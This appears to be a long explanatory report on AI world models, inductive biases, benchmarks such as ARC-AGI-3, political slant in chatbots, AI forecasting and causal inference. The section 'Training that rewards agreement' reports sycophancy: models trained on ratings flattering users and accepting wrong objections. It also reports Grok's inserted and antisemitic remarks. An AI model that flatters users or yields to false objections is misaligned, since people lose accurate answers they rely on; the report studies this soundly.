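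The encoder can also ignore its input and output the same list for every picture, which makes prediction perfect but the model worthless. Designers have to prevent this *collapse*. LeWorldModel, a recent design that Zhu describes, adds a term to the loss that pushes the lists to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution, so that different scenes can't all get the same list.

In a less obvious version of the same failure, an encoder may keep what is easy to predict and discard what matters. For example, a ball that rolls out between two parked cars is small, sudden and hard to predict, but a driver needs to know about it more than about anything else in view. A low prediction loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a summary meets Zhu's criterion for a good one, *control sufficiency*, which requires that an agent working from the summary be able to do as well as one working from the whole history.

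**Planning inside the model.** Dreamer, a line of reinforcement-learning systems, also predicts in a compressed representation, but its loss includes a term for reconstructing the observation. This helps prevent collapse, because a model can't reconstruct different observations from a constant representation. The term does least to preserve small objects. An object 10 pixels square covers a ten-thousandth of an image 1,000 pixels square, so leaving it out barely increases the loss. Other designs drop the reconstruction and predict rewards or values instead, which brings them close to the value equivalence described earlier.

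Dreamer then improves its policy inside the model. It generates imagined sequences of states, actions and rewards, and adjusts the policy to earn more reward in them, which requires far less trial and error in the real world. Other systems compare several sequences of actions in the model, carry out only the first action of the best one, then observe the result and plan again. These repeated observations keep errors from accumulating, so such a planner can manage with a model that stays accurate for only a short time. For the same reason, the number of seconds a simulation stays consistent is a fair measure of Genie but not of JEPA or Dreamer, which are better judged over their planning horizon.

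Planning also raises a problem that prediction doesn't, because a planner tends to choose plans that its model overrates. Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and its model misjudges each of them independently, with a standard deviation of one point. The top-ranked plan will look about 2.5 points better than it is. The more extensively a planner searches, the more likely it is to choose a plan that looks best only because the model is wrong about it. Zhu adds that a learned model is least reliable for sequences unlike its training data, and an extensive search is likely to find such sequences.

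**Predicting the next word.** A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and is scored by the same loss, −log p. Text often describes actions and their results, so this objective trains several kinds of prediction at once. To continue "she let go of the glass and it", a model has to predict the consequence of an action, while to continue "the floor was wet because somebody had", it has to infer an action from its consequence. Zhu argues that language models may acquire implicit representations of the world in this way.

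Text leaves out what writers don't bother to record, such as how hard to squeeze a wet plate. The training loss also doesn't require the model to keep a single consistent state. Two descriptions of the same room should support the same conclusions, but the loss penalizes a model for treating them differently only if the training text happens to expose the difference.

### Telling a model from an imitation

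A low loss is therefore weak evidence of a world model. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns that hold six discs each. A program that always lists all seven columns as legal moves will be right for at least the first six moves of any game, and usually for much longer, without any representation of the board. The proof that general agents contain world models does not establish that a predictor contains one, because the proof covers agents competent at many goals, and a predictor may be good at only one task.

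In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for tests that such a program would fail. They mainly studied transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York, without a map. The networks still produced good routes between pairs of origins and destinations that were absent from training.

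One test compares different routes to the same corner. On a regular grid, "north, then east" and "east, then north" end in the same place, so any sequence of turns that is possible after one must be possible after the other. A network with a coherent map will treat the two routes alike. Vafa and colleagues tested a network trained on random walks through the city. It scored 100% when they looked only one turn ahead, which is how people usually test such networks, but 50% when they used sequences of turns as long as needed to tell two places apart.

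In the other test, the researchers forced a detour by replacing the network's chosen turn with a different legal one partway through a route. Anyone with a map in their head would find another way, but the networks often couldn't, although their undisturbed routes had been good.

The same study suggests that the training data may be part of the problem. Vafa and colleagues also tested two existing networks that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, one trained on synthetic games and the other on championship games. When the researchers swapped a move for another legal one, the network trained on synthetic games kept playing almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. This is probably because champions avoid most of the positions that legal play can reach, so their games contain little information about those positions. Including plenty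 of bad moves in the data should therefore make a model more robust, but the taxi result suggests that this may not be enough, since random walks include bad turns too.

Both of these tests require the tester to know the true map. The follow-up on orbits, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), also compares a model with a known truth, but it can detect a subtler failure, in which a model makes excellent predictions from the wrong mechanism. The study trained a transformer on the paths of planets around their suns. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the network was about the size of GPT-2 and the datasets had up to 20 billion tokens. The network predicted the paths very accurately.

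The researchers then used what they call an inductive bias probe. They gave the trained network a small amount of data on a related task, predicting the force on a planet, and watched how it extrapolated. They reasoned that a little data fits many possible answers, so the network's choice among them would reveal its assumptions. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics would tend to predict forces that weaken with the square of the distance, so that a planet twice as far from its sun feels a quarter of the pull. This network didn't, and the formula they found to best fit its predictions made no physical sense.

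An orbit is very nearly an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and a few past positions are enough to fix its shape. A network that can read back over a planet's history can therefore continue the curve without any notion of force, much as Kepler described the orbits decades before Newton explained them. Lacking that notion becomes a drawback when the problem changes. In the 2025 study, models that did better on the probe also did better when retrained for new tasks that depend on the same underlying world.

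*From Kepler to Newton* examines why the network didn't learn gravity even with so much data. Its full title points to inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one explanation over others that fit the same data. If that is right, training such a network on more orbits won't get it from Kepler's ellipses to Newton's law of gravity, because an ellipse already fits every orbit.

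### Unknown rules: ARC-AGI-3

These studies tested small networks trained on a single kind of data, so today's largest systems may not fail in the same way. A better test for those is ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and then win. People can solve every game, but the best score for a leading AI model at the release was 0.50%.

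That gap closed within months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in early September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness.

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it compresses long histories so that earlier work stays usable. The adapter raises scores more than extra reasoning does. Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none" scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

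OpenAI had already noticed the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder put GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score with the new settings at 38.3%. ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the fair comparison between companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the many reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with an older model's Standard score.

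The gap between the two harnesses is still relevant to world models. These systems could work out the rules of a game but kept losing part of what they had worked out, and this seems to have held them back. The thermostat that didn't keep its readings had a similar problem and never got past 28%, however good its model of windows was.

One of Astra's notes reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". It records the time, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way it faces, which together form a state in the sense used throughout this report. Other notes hold rules for how objects interact and plans as ordered lists of moves. In a separate set-up where Astra could also write and run code, it built programs for a maze game with guards. One modelled the guards' patrols and another checked Astra's predictions against what it then saw, so Astra had in effect reinvented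 the cycle of forecasting and correcting.

It also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. It seems unlikely that a system could do this by imitating surface features of games it had seen before, since the environments are new to it and wasted moves count against it. A test directly comparable to the taxi detour would change a rule halfway through a game and count the moves the system needs to recover.

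*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a later score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a provider adapter. It also reports 72.56% for the winner of a separate contest, whose winning entries are open source and can run offline.

### From the games to the laundry

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says that the games make the same demands on an agent as real tasks, including novelty, ambiguity and planning. That is fair, but the games are still much easier than the real world. ARC Prize acknowledges that their rules are deterministic, their goals are closed-ended, and their format is tightly bounded. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

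A learner needs far fewer observations when its environment is deterministic. In a game where the same move in the same state always has the same effect, one try is enough to learn a transition. In the heated room, a learner needs about 64 tries to estimate a probability of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.05. If the state includes a window that the learner can't see, it first has to work out which of those tries were made in the same state.

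A benchmark from November 2026 shows how wide the gap can be. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test by the company Artificial Analysis in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice runs per task before being tested in unfamiliar scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, and all nine models got full marks for walking round a warehouse without disturbing the packages. But none put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they racked five dishes in total. In a further experiment, the testers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once.

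Poor world models may not explain all of this. The persistent problem was grasping, and a system may correctly identify where a sock should go but still be unable to pick it up. In another experiment that Laurente-Ticong reports, the company Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software, and in all 10 with better software and the same model. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

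Still, the pattern fits the data the models learned from. The models do well with positions, routes and rules, which are easy to express in words and symbols. The friction of wet porcelain and the way a shirt folds under three fingers hardly appear in text, and a camera captures only part of them. To model those things, a system will need observations that contain them, most likely from touching the objects itself.

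## Which biases must be removed and which a learner needs

Touch sensors would give a robot new observations, but no set of observations, however large, settles what happens in a case that nobody has observed. To predict that case, a learner needs an inductive bias, a preference among explanations that fit its data equally well. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner without one can't go beyond what it has already seen. A world model therefore needs some biases. Its builder can realistically aim to remove *distorting biases*, which are systematic errors in observations, data or training that move conclusions away from the truth, and to choose the remaining assumptions well.

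### Eight rules for one lamp

Suppose three switches, A, B and C, control a lamp through hidden wiring. The switches have eight possible settings, and someone has tried five of them:

| A | B | C | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | down | off |
| down | down | up | off |
| down | up | down | off |
| up | down | down | on |
| up | down | up | on |

The untried settings are "only B and C up", "only A and B up" and "all three up". The lamp could be on or off in each, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete rules fit everything observed. One is "the lamp follows A", which predicts off, on, on for the untried settings, in that order. Another is "on if A is up and B is down", which predicts off, off, off. A third, "on if A is up, or if B and C are both up", predicts on, on, on.

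For each untried setting, four of the eight rules turn the lamp on and four leave it off, so a learner that treats all eight alike has no reason to predict one outcome over the other. Whatever three guesses it makes, all three are right under one rule, two are right under three rules, one is right under another three, and none is right under the last. The average is 1.5 right out of 3, the same as for tossing a coin.

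Without any biases, a learner can't use the settings it has tried to predict the ones it hasn't. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings, and after trying a million different ones, the learner still has no basis for predicting the other 48,576.

If the learner breaks the tie by assuming that only one switch matters, "the lamp follows A" is the only rule left, and it predicts the lamp's state in all three untried settings. The five observations don't support that assumption over the alternatives. If the wiring is really "A, or B and C together", the learner will get one of the three settings wrong, and if it is "A but not B", it will get two wrong.

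### The no free lunch theorem

David Wolpert proved a general version of this result in 1996, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. For any two learning methods, there are "as many" possible worlds in which the first makes fewer errors on unseen cases as worlds in which the second does. This *no free lunch theorem* applies even to the way scientists choose between methods. In cross-validation, they hold back some data, train several methods on the rest and keep the one that best predicts the held-back data. Wolpert showed that, averaged over all possible worlds, this does only as well as "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the method that predicts worst.

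That average gives every world equal weight. It therefore treats a lamp wired to follow one switch as no more likely than a lamp that follows any arbitrary list of ons and offs, and few people who have used a lamp would agree. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that he uses equal weights as a mathematical tool and doesn't recommend believing in them. He concludes from the theorem that a method does well only to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it is used on.

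The usual reply is that our world is far from typical. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this precise by measuring how far data can be compressed. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Random data almost never has a short program, since at most one string of bits in 512 can be shortened by even ten bits. But Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in a range of real datasets, and the labels shrank far more than would be likely by chance.

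Goldblum and colleagues also found that networks favour simple patterns. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave higher probabilities to number sequences that a short formula could generate, and larger versions did so more strongly. Even untrained networks with random weights had some of this preference. In another experiment, they rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into pictures and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The networks learned from the pictures even though these had no meaningful spatial structure. They conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle a wide range of problems.

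Wolpert would not accept the bare claim that the real world is orderly, because a learner could be tuned to the wrong kind of order. The experiments go further by showing that the networks favor the kind of order found in the data. They can't answer the objection completely, because they use datasets that people have already collected, and expecting the next one to be similar is itself an induction. That induction seems reasonable, and all of science relies on it. But a learner that prefers simple descriptions doesn't always find the one we want. For example, it could describe an orbit very simply as an ellipse without representing gravity.

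### The nearest thing to an unbiased learner

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner that allows for any pattern a computer could generate. *Solomonoff induction* starts with every possible program and gives each a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits. It drops programs whose output contradicts the observations, then predicts by a weighted vote of the rest.

Suppose there are only two programs. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 over and over. The other is 18 bits long and prints 01 three times, then only 1s. Both fit the observations 010101, but the shorter one has 2^8 = 256 times the weight, so the next digit is 0 with a probability of 256/257, or 99.6%. If the next digit is 1 instead, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one gets all the weight.

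*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out a general guarantee for learners that combine predictors in this way. It applies when the score is the −log p penalty used to train language models, measured in bits. If a predictor in the mixture has a starting weight of 2^−100, the combined learner's total penalty can never exceed that predictor's by more than 100 bits, even over a trillion digits.

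No computer can run the full method. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the core of the argument in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can build a sequence that the predictor fails to learn. At each step, the program runs the predictor and then writes down a digit to which the predictor gave a probability of 50% or less. The sequence is a computable pattern because a program produces it, yet the predictor never does better on it than a coin flip. Every predictor that runs on a computer therefore misses some computable pattern, so a learner that misses none can't run on a computer.

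One can approximate Solomonoff's learner by limiting how long each program may run, but Sterkenburg points out that any such approximation loses the guarantee. The ideal version also makes a very broad assumption about nature, that whatever produces the observations follows rules a computer could follow.

The choice of programming language adds another bias, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. If a different language expresses the second program above in 5 bits while the first still takes 10, the weights reverse and the next digit has a 97% probability of being 1. Defenders answer that any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translator of fixed length, so enough data will outweigh the difference. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), argue that the choice matters only for short sequences, and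 that one can make any sequence long by putting existing scientific knowledge in front of it.

A translator of fixed length can still be very long, though, and one of 1,000 bits would allow the weights to differ by a factor of 2^1000. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that any behavior counts as optimal under some choice of language. It also examines averaging over all the languages as a remedy, but this yields the same class of learners because someone still has to choose each language's weight. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that long-run agreement is promised only for the uncomputable version, and that computable approximations may disagree forever.

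Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. The guarantee holds as long as every candidate gets some weight, even if short programs don't get more. He recommends studying which assumptions a given method makes, and what kind of data they suit, instead of looking for a universal learner. A builder can do this by writing down the assumptions and testing the model on cases where they might fail.

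### Data that doesn't match the world

Distorting biases are easier to deal with, at least where the truth is known. The most familiar kind comes from unrepresentative data. Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on records in which 90% of the patients are under 60, and the model is wrong about 5% of the younger patients and 20% of the older ones. Its error rate on similar records is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. On a ward where half the patients are over 60, the rate rises to 12.5%.

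The problem isn't visible in the single figure of 6.5%, so the standard check is to measure errors separately for each group. The hospital can then collect more records from older patients, or give each of their records nine times the weight of a younger patient's during training, so that the two groups count equally. Weighting can't help with patients who are missing from the records. It also doesn't show what causes a disease, because an accurate sample can still contain misleading associations, such as the one between rulers and malignant lesions.

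Specifying what the data should represent is much harder for language models. English makes up more than 40% of Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for training, though fewer than one in five people speak English. Matching each language's share of the data to its share of speakers would make the data more representative of people, but not necessarily more accurate about chemistry.

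### Training that rewards agreement

Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate an answer higher when it agrees with them, so a model can get better ratings by telling users what they already believe. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. The company later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, which had weakened the signals that limited flattery.

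To measure sycophancy, testers ask a question with a known answer, dispute the model's reply and count how often it changes its answer. Aaron Fanous and colleagues did this with mathematical and medical questions in *SycEval* (2025), using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that are now well out of date. The models changed their answers in about 58% of cases, moving to a correct answer in about 44% of all cases and to an incorrect one in about 15%.

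The 15% is the clearest evidence of distortion, because in those cases the model accepted a wrong objection. The 44% is harder to interpret. A model that gives up a wrong answer may have reconsidered it, as it should, or it may agree with everybody. Researchers can tell these apart by objecting in the same words to right and wrong answers. A model that responds to evidence will keep most of its right answers and give up most of its wrong ones.

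### Slants that a developer sets

A developer can also deliberately change a model's conclusions through its training or its *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. xAI aims to seek truth, but in May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. The company apologised and blamed a faulty update to Grok's instructions.

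Those incidents were obvious to anyone who read the replies. To look for steadier slants, the Washington Post put political questions to six models in June 2026. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, each model had to answer in 30 words, and a reporter judged whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both:

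| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Gab markets Arya as a conservative model, so its result suggests that a company can't easily remove a slant by announcing a different one. The evidence that Grok leans left is thin. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that it does because it learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their answers. But GPT-5.5's one purely right-leaning answer made up 3% of its total, so there were probably about 30 questions. If so, Grok gave 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The Decoder also notes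 that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, in line with Musk's own, and infers that somebody intervened, which is possible but can't be established from one answer.

A study from October 2026 makes it easier to guess where a model's political slant comes from. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. Parikh then tried 30 races with web search off. GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined to answer five times, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. Grok made no choice in 27 races and chose Democrats in the other three.

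GPT's preference therefore seems to come mostly from the trained model, while Grok's seems to come from what it looks up. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers. However, 30 races is a small sample, and each request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens of hidden text that the researchers could not read or remove.

OpenAI objected that the study used its developer interface and a prompt that demanded a name, whereas the ordinary ChatGPT app declines to recommend candidates. Parikh replied that simple prompts bypass the refusal, and that the same leanings could affect answers to milder questions about which issues matter. In Grok's favour, it was more likely than GPT to look up both candidates, and more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal.

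### Neutrality as a purchasing rule

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that makes truth-seeking and neutrality conditions for selling language models to the US government. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), defines truth-seeking as answering factual questions truthfully, prioritising historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admitting uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It defines neutrality as not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

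The order has a good example in its favor. One image generator produced false pictures of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers, changing their race or sex, because its developer had trained it to put diversity ahead of accuracy. The order also does not restrict private use of AI, and it lets companies comply with the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as their system prompts.

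One objection to the order is that a rule of neutrality should not name one side's ideas as its example of dogma. The order counts incorporating concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as DEI. Researchers study both empirically, so an honest answer to a factual question may have to discuss them. The order's two principles can then conflict, and a company that wants the contract may avoid the subject to be safe.

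The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which puts the order into practice, restates the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions in May. At a minimum, a seller must supply its acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, guides for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency may also ask for the results of bias tests, including tests with paired prompts. For example, a tester might request one essay for a tax rise and another against it, then compare their quality.

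Prompt pairs can expose uneven treatment even when nobody agrees on the right answer. But the memo sets no pass mark, so two agencies could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. The memo will also lapse after two years unless the Office renews it.

A pass mark would be hard to set. The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* quotes Andrew Hall of Stanford University, who points out that most political questions require people to add their values to the facts. No answer on the death penalty is simply true, so the Post's test measures only how often a model presents one side, not how far it is from the truth. On a question with a settled answer, such as whether vaccines cause autism, giving both sides equal space would be a distortion.

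### A score for seeing clearly

Forecasts of definite events avoid this difficulty because they can eventually be checked against what happened. A forecaster has good *calibration* if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. The *Brier score* measures overall accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

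Here are two invented forecasters and five events:

| Event | Happened? | Ana's forecast | Ana's penalty | Ben's forecast | Ben's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 2 | yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 3 | yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 4 | no | 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.81 |
| 5 | no | 60% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.24 | | 0.17 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, since three of her five 60% events happened. Ben is overconfident: he gave 90% to four events, and only three of them happened. Yet Ben has the better score, because he told the fifth event apart from the others and Ana told nothing apart from anything. Her 0.24 barely improves on the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. If Ben had said 75% where he said 90%, his score would have improved to 0.15. (Five events are far too few to judge real forecasters.)

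The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying so, and 0.30 for claiming to be certain it will happen.

Good overall calibration can hide a distorting bias. Suppose a system assigns a 70% probability to each of 100 election forecasts, 50 in rich countries and 50 in poor ones. If 45 of the first group and 25 of the second come true, the system looks perfectly calibrated, because 70 of the 100 came true. But the probabilities should have been 90% for the rich countries and 50% for the poor ones, so a tester has to check calibration within groups, just as the hospital had to check its errors.

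### How AI forecasters compare with people

Until recently, people were clearly ahead of AI at forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports the results of quarterly contests between professional forecasters and a team of the best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 11 to 29. As late as February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would not pass its professionals until mid-2027.

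On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Several hundred entrants had made forecasts on topics including the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning AI. But the human entrants may not have been the world's best, and the cup covers only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with a forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition matches.

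ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, provides a more systematic comparison because it includes *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that there was no longer a statistically significant difference between several AI systems and superforecasters. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that chance could easily produce such a result between equally skilled forecasters, which is consistent with parity but doesn't prove it.

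The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

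*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem. Some ForecastBench questions give forecasters the current price from a prediction market, which is already a good forecast. None of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, clearly beat that price. A system can therefore do well on these questions by copying the price, without much of a world model of its own.

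Even with these reservations, AI forecasters have become very good in about a year, in large part because they can read so much. For one Metaculus question, a system from the company Preseen worked through Ethiopian election results published in Amharic. The forecasters' performance supports a modest version of the claim that an AI could see more of the world than people do, and see it more clearly, for well-defined questions that resolve within months. Their ability to answer *if*-questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, is less settled. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on those when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

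### Whether evolution favours true perception

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman doubts that even people see the world as it is. He thinks evolution shaped perception to be useful, and that useful perceptions need not resemble reality. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) explains his analogy with a computer desktop, where people work with file icons, which are useful because they hide the circuits, and never see what a file really is.

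The case rests partly on simulations by Hoffman and two colleagues, summarised in *Building the Observer into the System* (2014), in which agents competed for resources. Agents that responded only to payoffs outcompeted agents that responded to the actual amount of each resource. Hoffman and others later proved a "Fitness Beats Truth" theorem. As *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) describes it, an animal that uses its senses only to maximise its payoff always drives to extinction a rival that first works out the most likely state of the world.

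An invented example shows how this can happen. Six kinds of territory, numbered from coldest (1) to hottest (6), are worth 0, 1, 3, 3, 1 and 0 to an animal. The animal has only two signals for telling them apart, and must choose between two territories picked at random. If the signals mean "cooler half" and "hotter half", they track temperature truthfully but don't help it choose, because both halves are worth the same on average, and it averages 1.33. If they mean "moderate" (3 and 4) and "extreme" (the rest), it averages 1.89, although the coldest and hottest territories now look identical to it.

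Suppose the same animal also has to hatch eggs, which do better in hotter territory and score from 1 to 6. The "moderate or extreme" signals are useless for this task, and an animal with them averages 3.5, while one with truthful signals averages 4.25. Marlene Berke and colleagues argued in reply in 2022, using their own evolutionary simulations, that if an animal's goals vary and its senses can't be rebuilt for each one, selection favours senses that represent the world truly. The theorem about general agents leads to a similar conclusion in a different way, since competence at many goals requires an accurate model.

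*Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* raises a related objection, using bees and bats to argue that navigating through space requires a true internal model, so that here "fitness needs truth". *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls the theorem's basic result circular, because evolution by definition favours whatever improves fitness. It also objects that the theorem gives no guidance on how an animal could find the features that matter. This is a serious practical gap, because in the example somebody already knew the payoffs before designing the signals, and often the easiest way to estimate a payoff is to work out what is there.

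Another objection is that Hoffman's argument undermines itself. People learned about evolution by looking at fossils and finches, so if perception reveals nothing true, they have little reason to believe the theory. Hoffman can answer that his theorem needs only an abstract, mathematical form of natural selection, but he still needs some reason to think that real animals evolved under the conditions the theorem assumes.

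His argument does hold for narrow goals, and false perception can even help a group. The simulations in *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) produced agents that cooperated because they misperceived their payoffs. An agent that suddenly saw the payoffs correctly could have gained for a while by exploiting its neighbours. A chatbot trained only to win thumbs-up ratings is like an animal with a single payoff, because it gains more from detecting what a user wants to hear than from working out what is true.

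## Finding causes

Even a system with no distorting biases and an accurate record of everything that had ever happened might be unable to determine what causes what, because different causes can produce identical records.

Take two lamps, A and B, in a warehouse. Over many years, a log shows both lamps on 40% of the time, both off 40% of the time, only A on 10% of the time and only B on 10% of the time. At least three kinds of wiring would produce this log:

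- Lamp A comes on at random half the time, and B matches it 80% of the time.
- Lamp B comes on at random half the time, and A matches it 80% of the time.
- A hidden timer is on half the time. A always matches the timer, and B matches it 80% of the time.

If someone forces A on by hand, B will be on 80% of the time with the first wiring but 50% of the time with the other two. A longer log wouldn't help to tell the three wirings apart.

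Exact times would help a little, because if A always comes on first, B can't be switching it on. But a hidden timer could still switch on A and then B, much as a falling barometer comes before a storm without causing it.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, sorts questions into three levels. *Seeing* concerns what goes with what, *doing* concerns what would happen if someone stepped in, and *imagining* concerns what would have happened otherwise. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, illustrates the second and third with an aspirin:

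| Level | Question | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How often do people who took aspirin lose their headache? | P(y\|x) |
| Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? | P(y\|do(x)) |
| Imagining | I took aspirin and my headache went. Was it the aspirin? | P(y_x'\|x, y) |

The "do" marks an *intervention*, in which someone sets a variable from outside instead of just observing it. For the lamps, P(B on | A on) is 0.8 with all three wirings, but P(B on | do(A on)) is 0.8 only with the first. The third row shows a *counterfactual* question, in which x and y are what happened and x' is the action not taken.

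Even a perfect experiment can leave a counterfactual question open. Suppose half the people given aspirin in a large trial lose their headache, and so do half the people not given it. Aspirin might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and keep everyone else from recovering. The trial would give the same result either way. Someone who took aspirin and got better would have recovered anyway in the first case, but not in the second. Pearl points out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that researchers can't re-run an experiment on people who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it.

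Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that gaps like these exist in almost every system, a result called the *causal hierarchy theorem*. Knowing the answer to every question about seeing isn't enough to answer every question about doing, and knowing the answer to every question about doing isn't enough to answer every question about imagining. The exceptions are so finely balanced that a system picked at random would have zero probability of being one.

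*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that the gap between seeing and doing never closes without assumptions, because observations alone can't answer every question about doing. The gap between doing and imagining can close, for example in a system where nothing is left to chance, so every re-run would go the same way.

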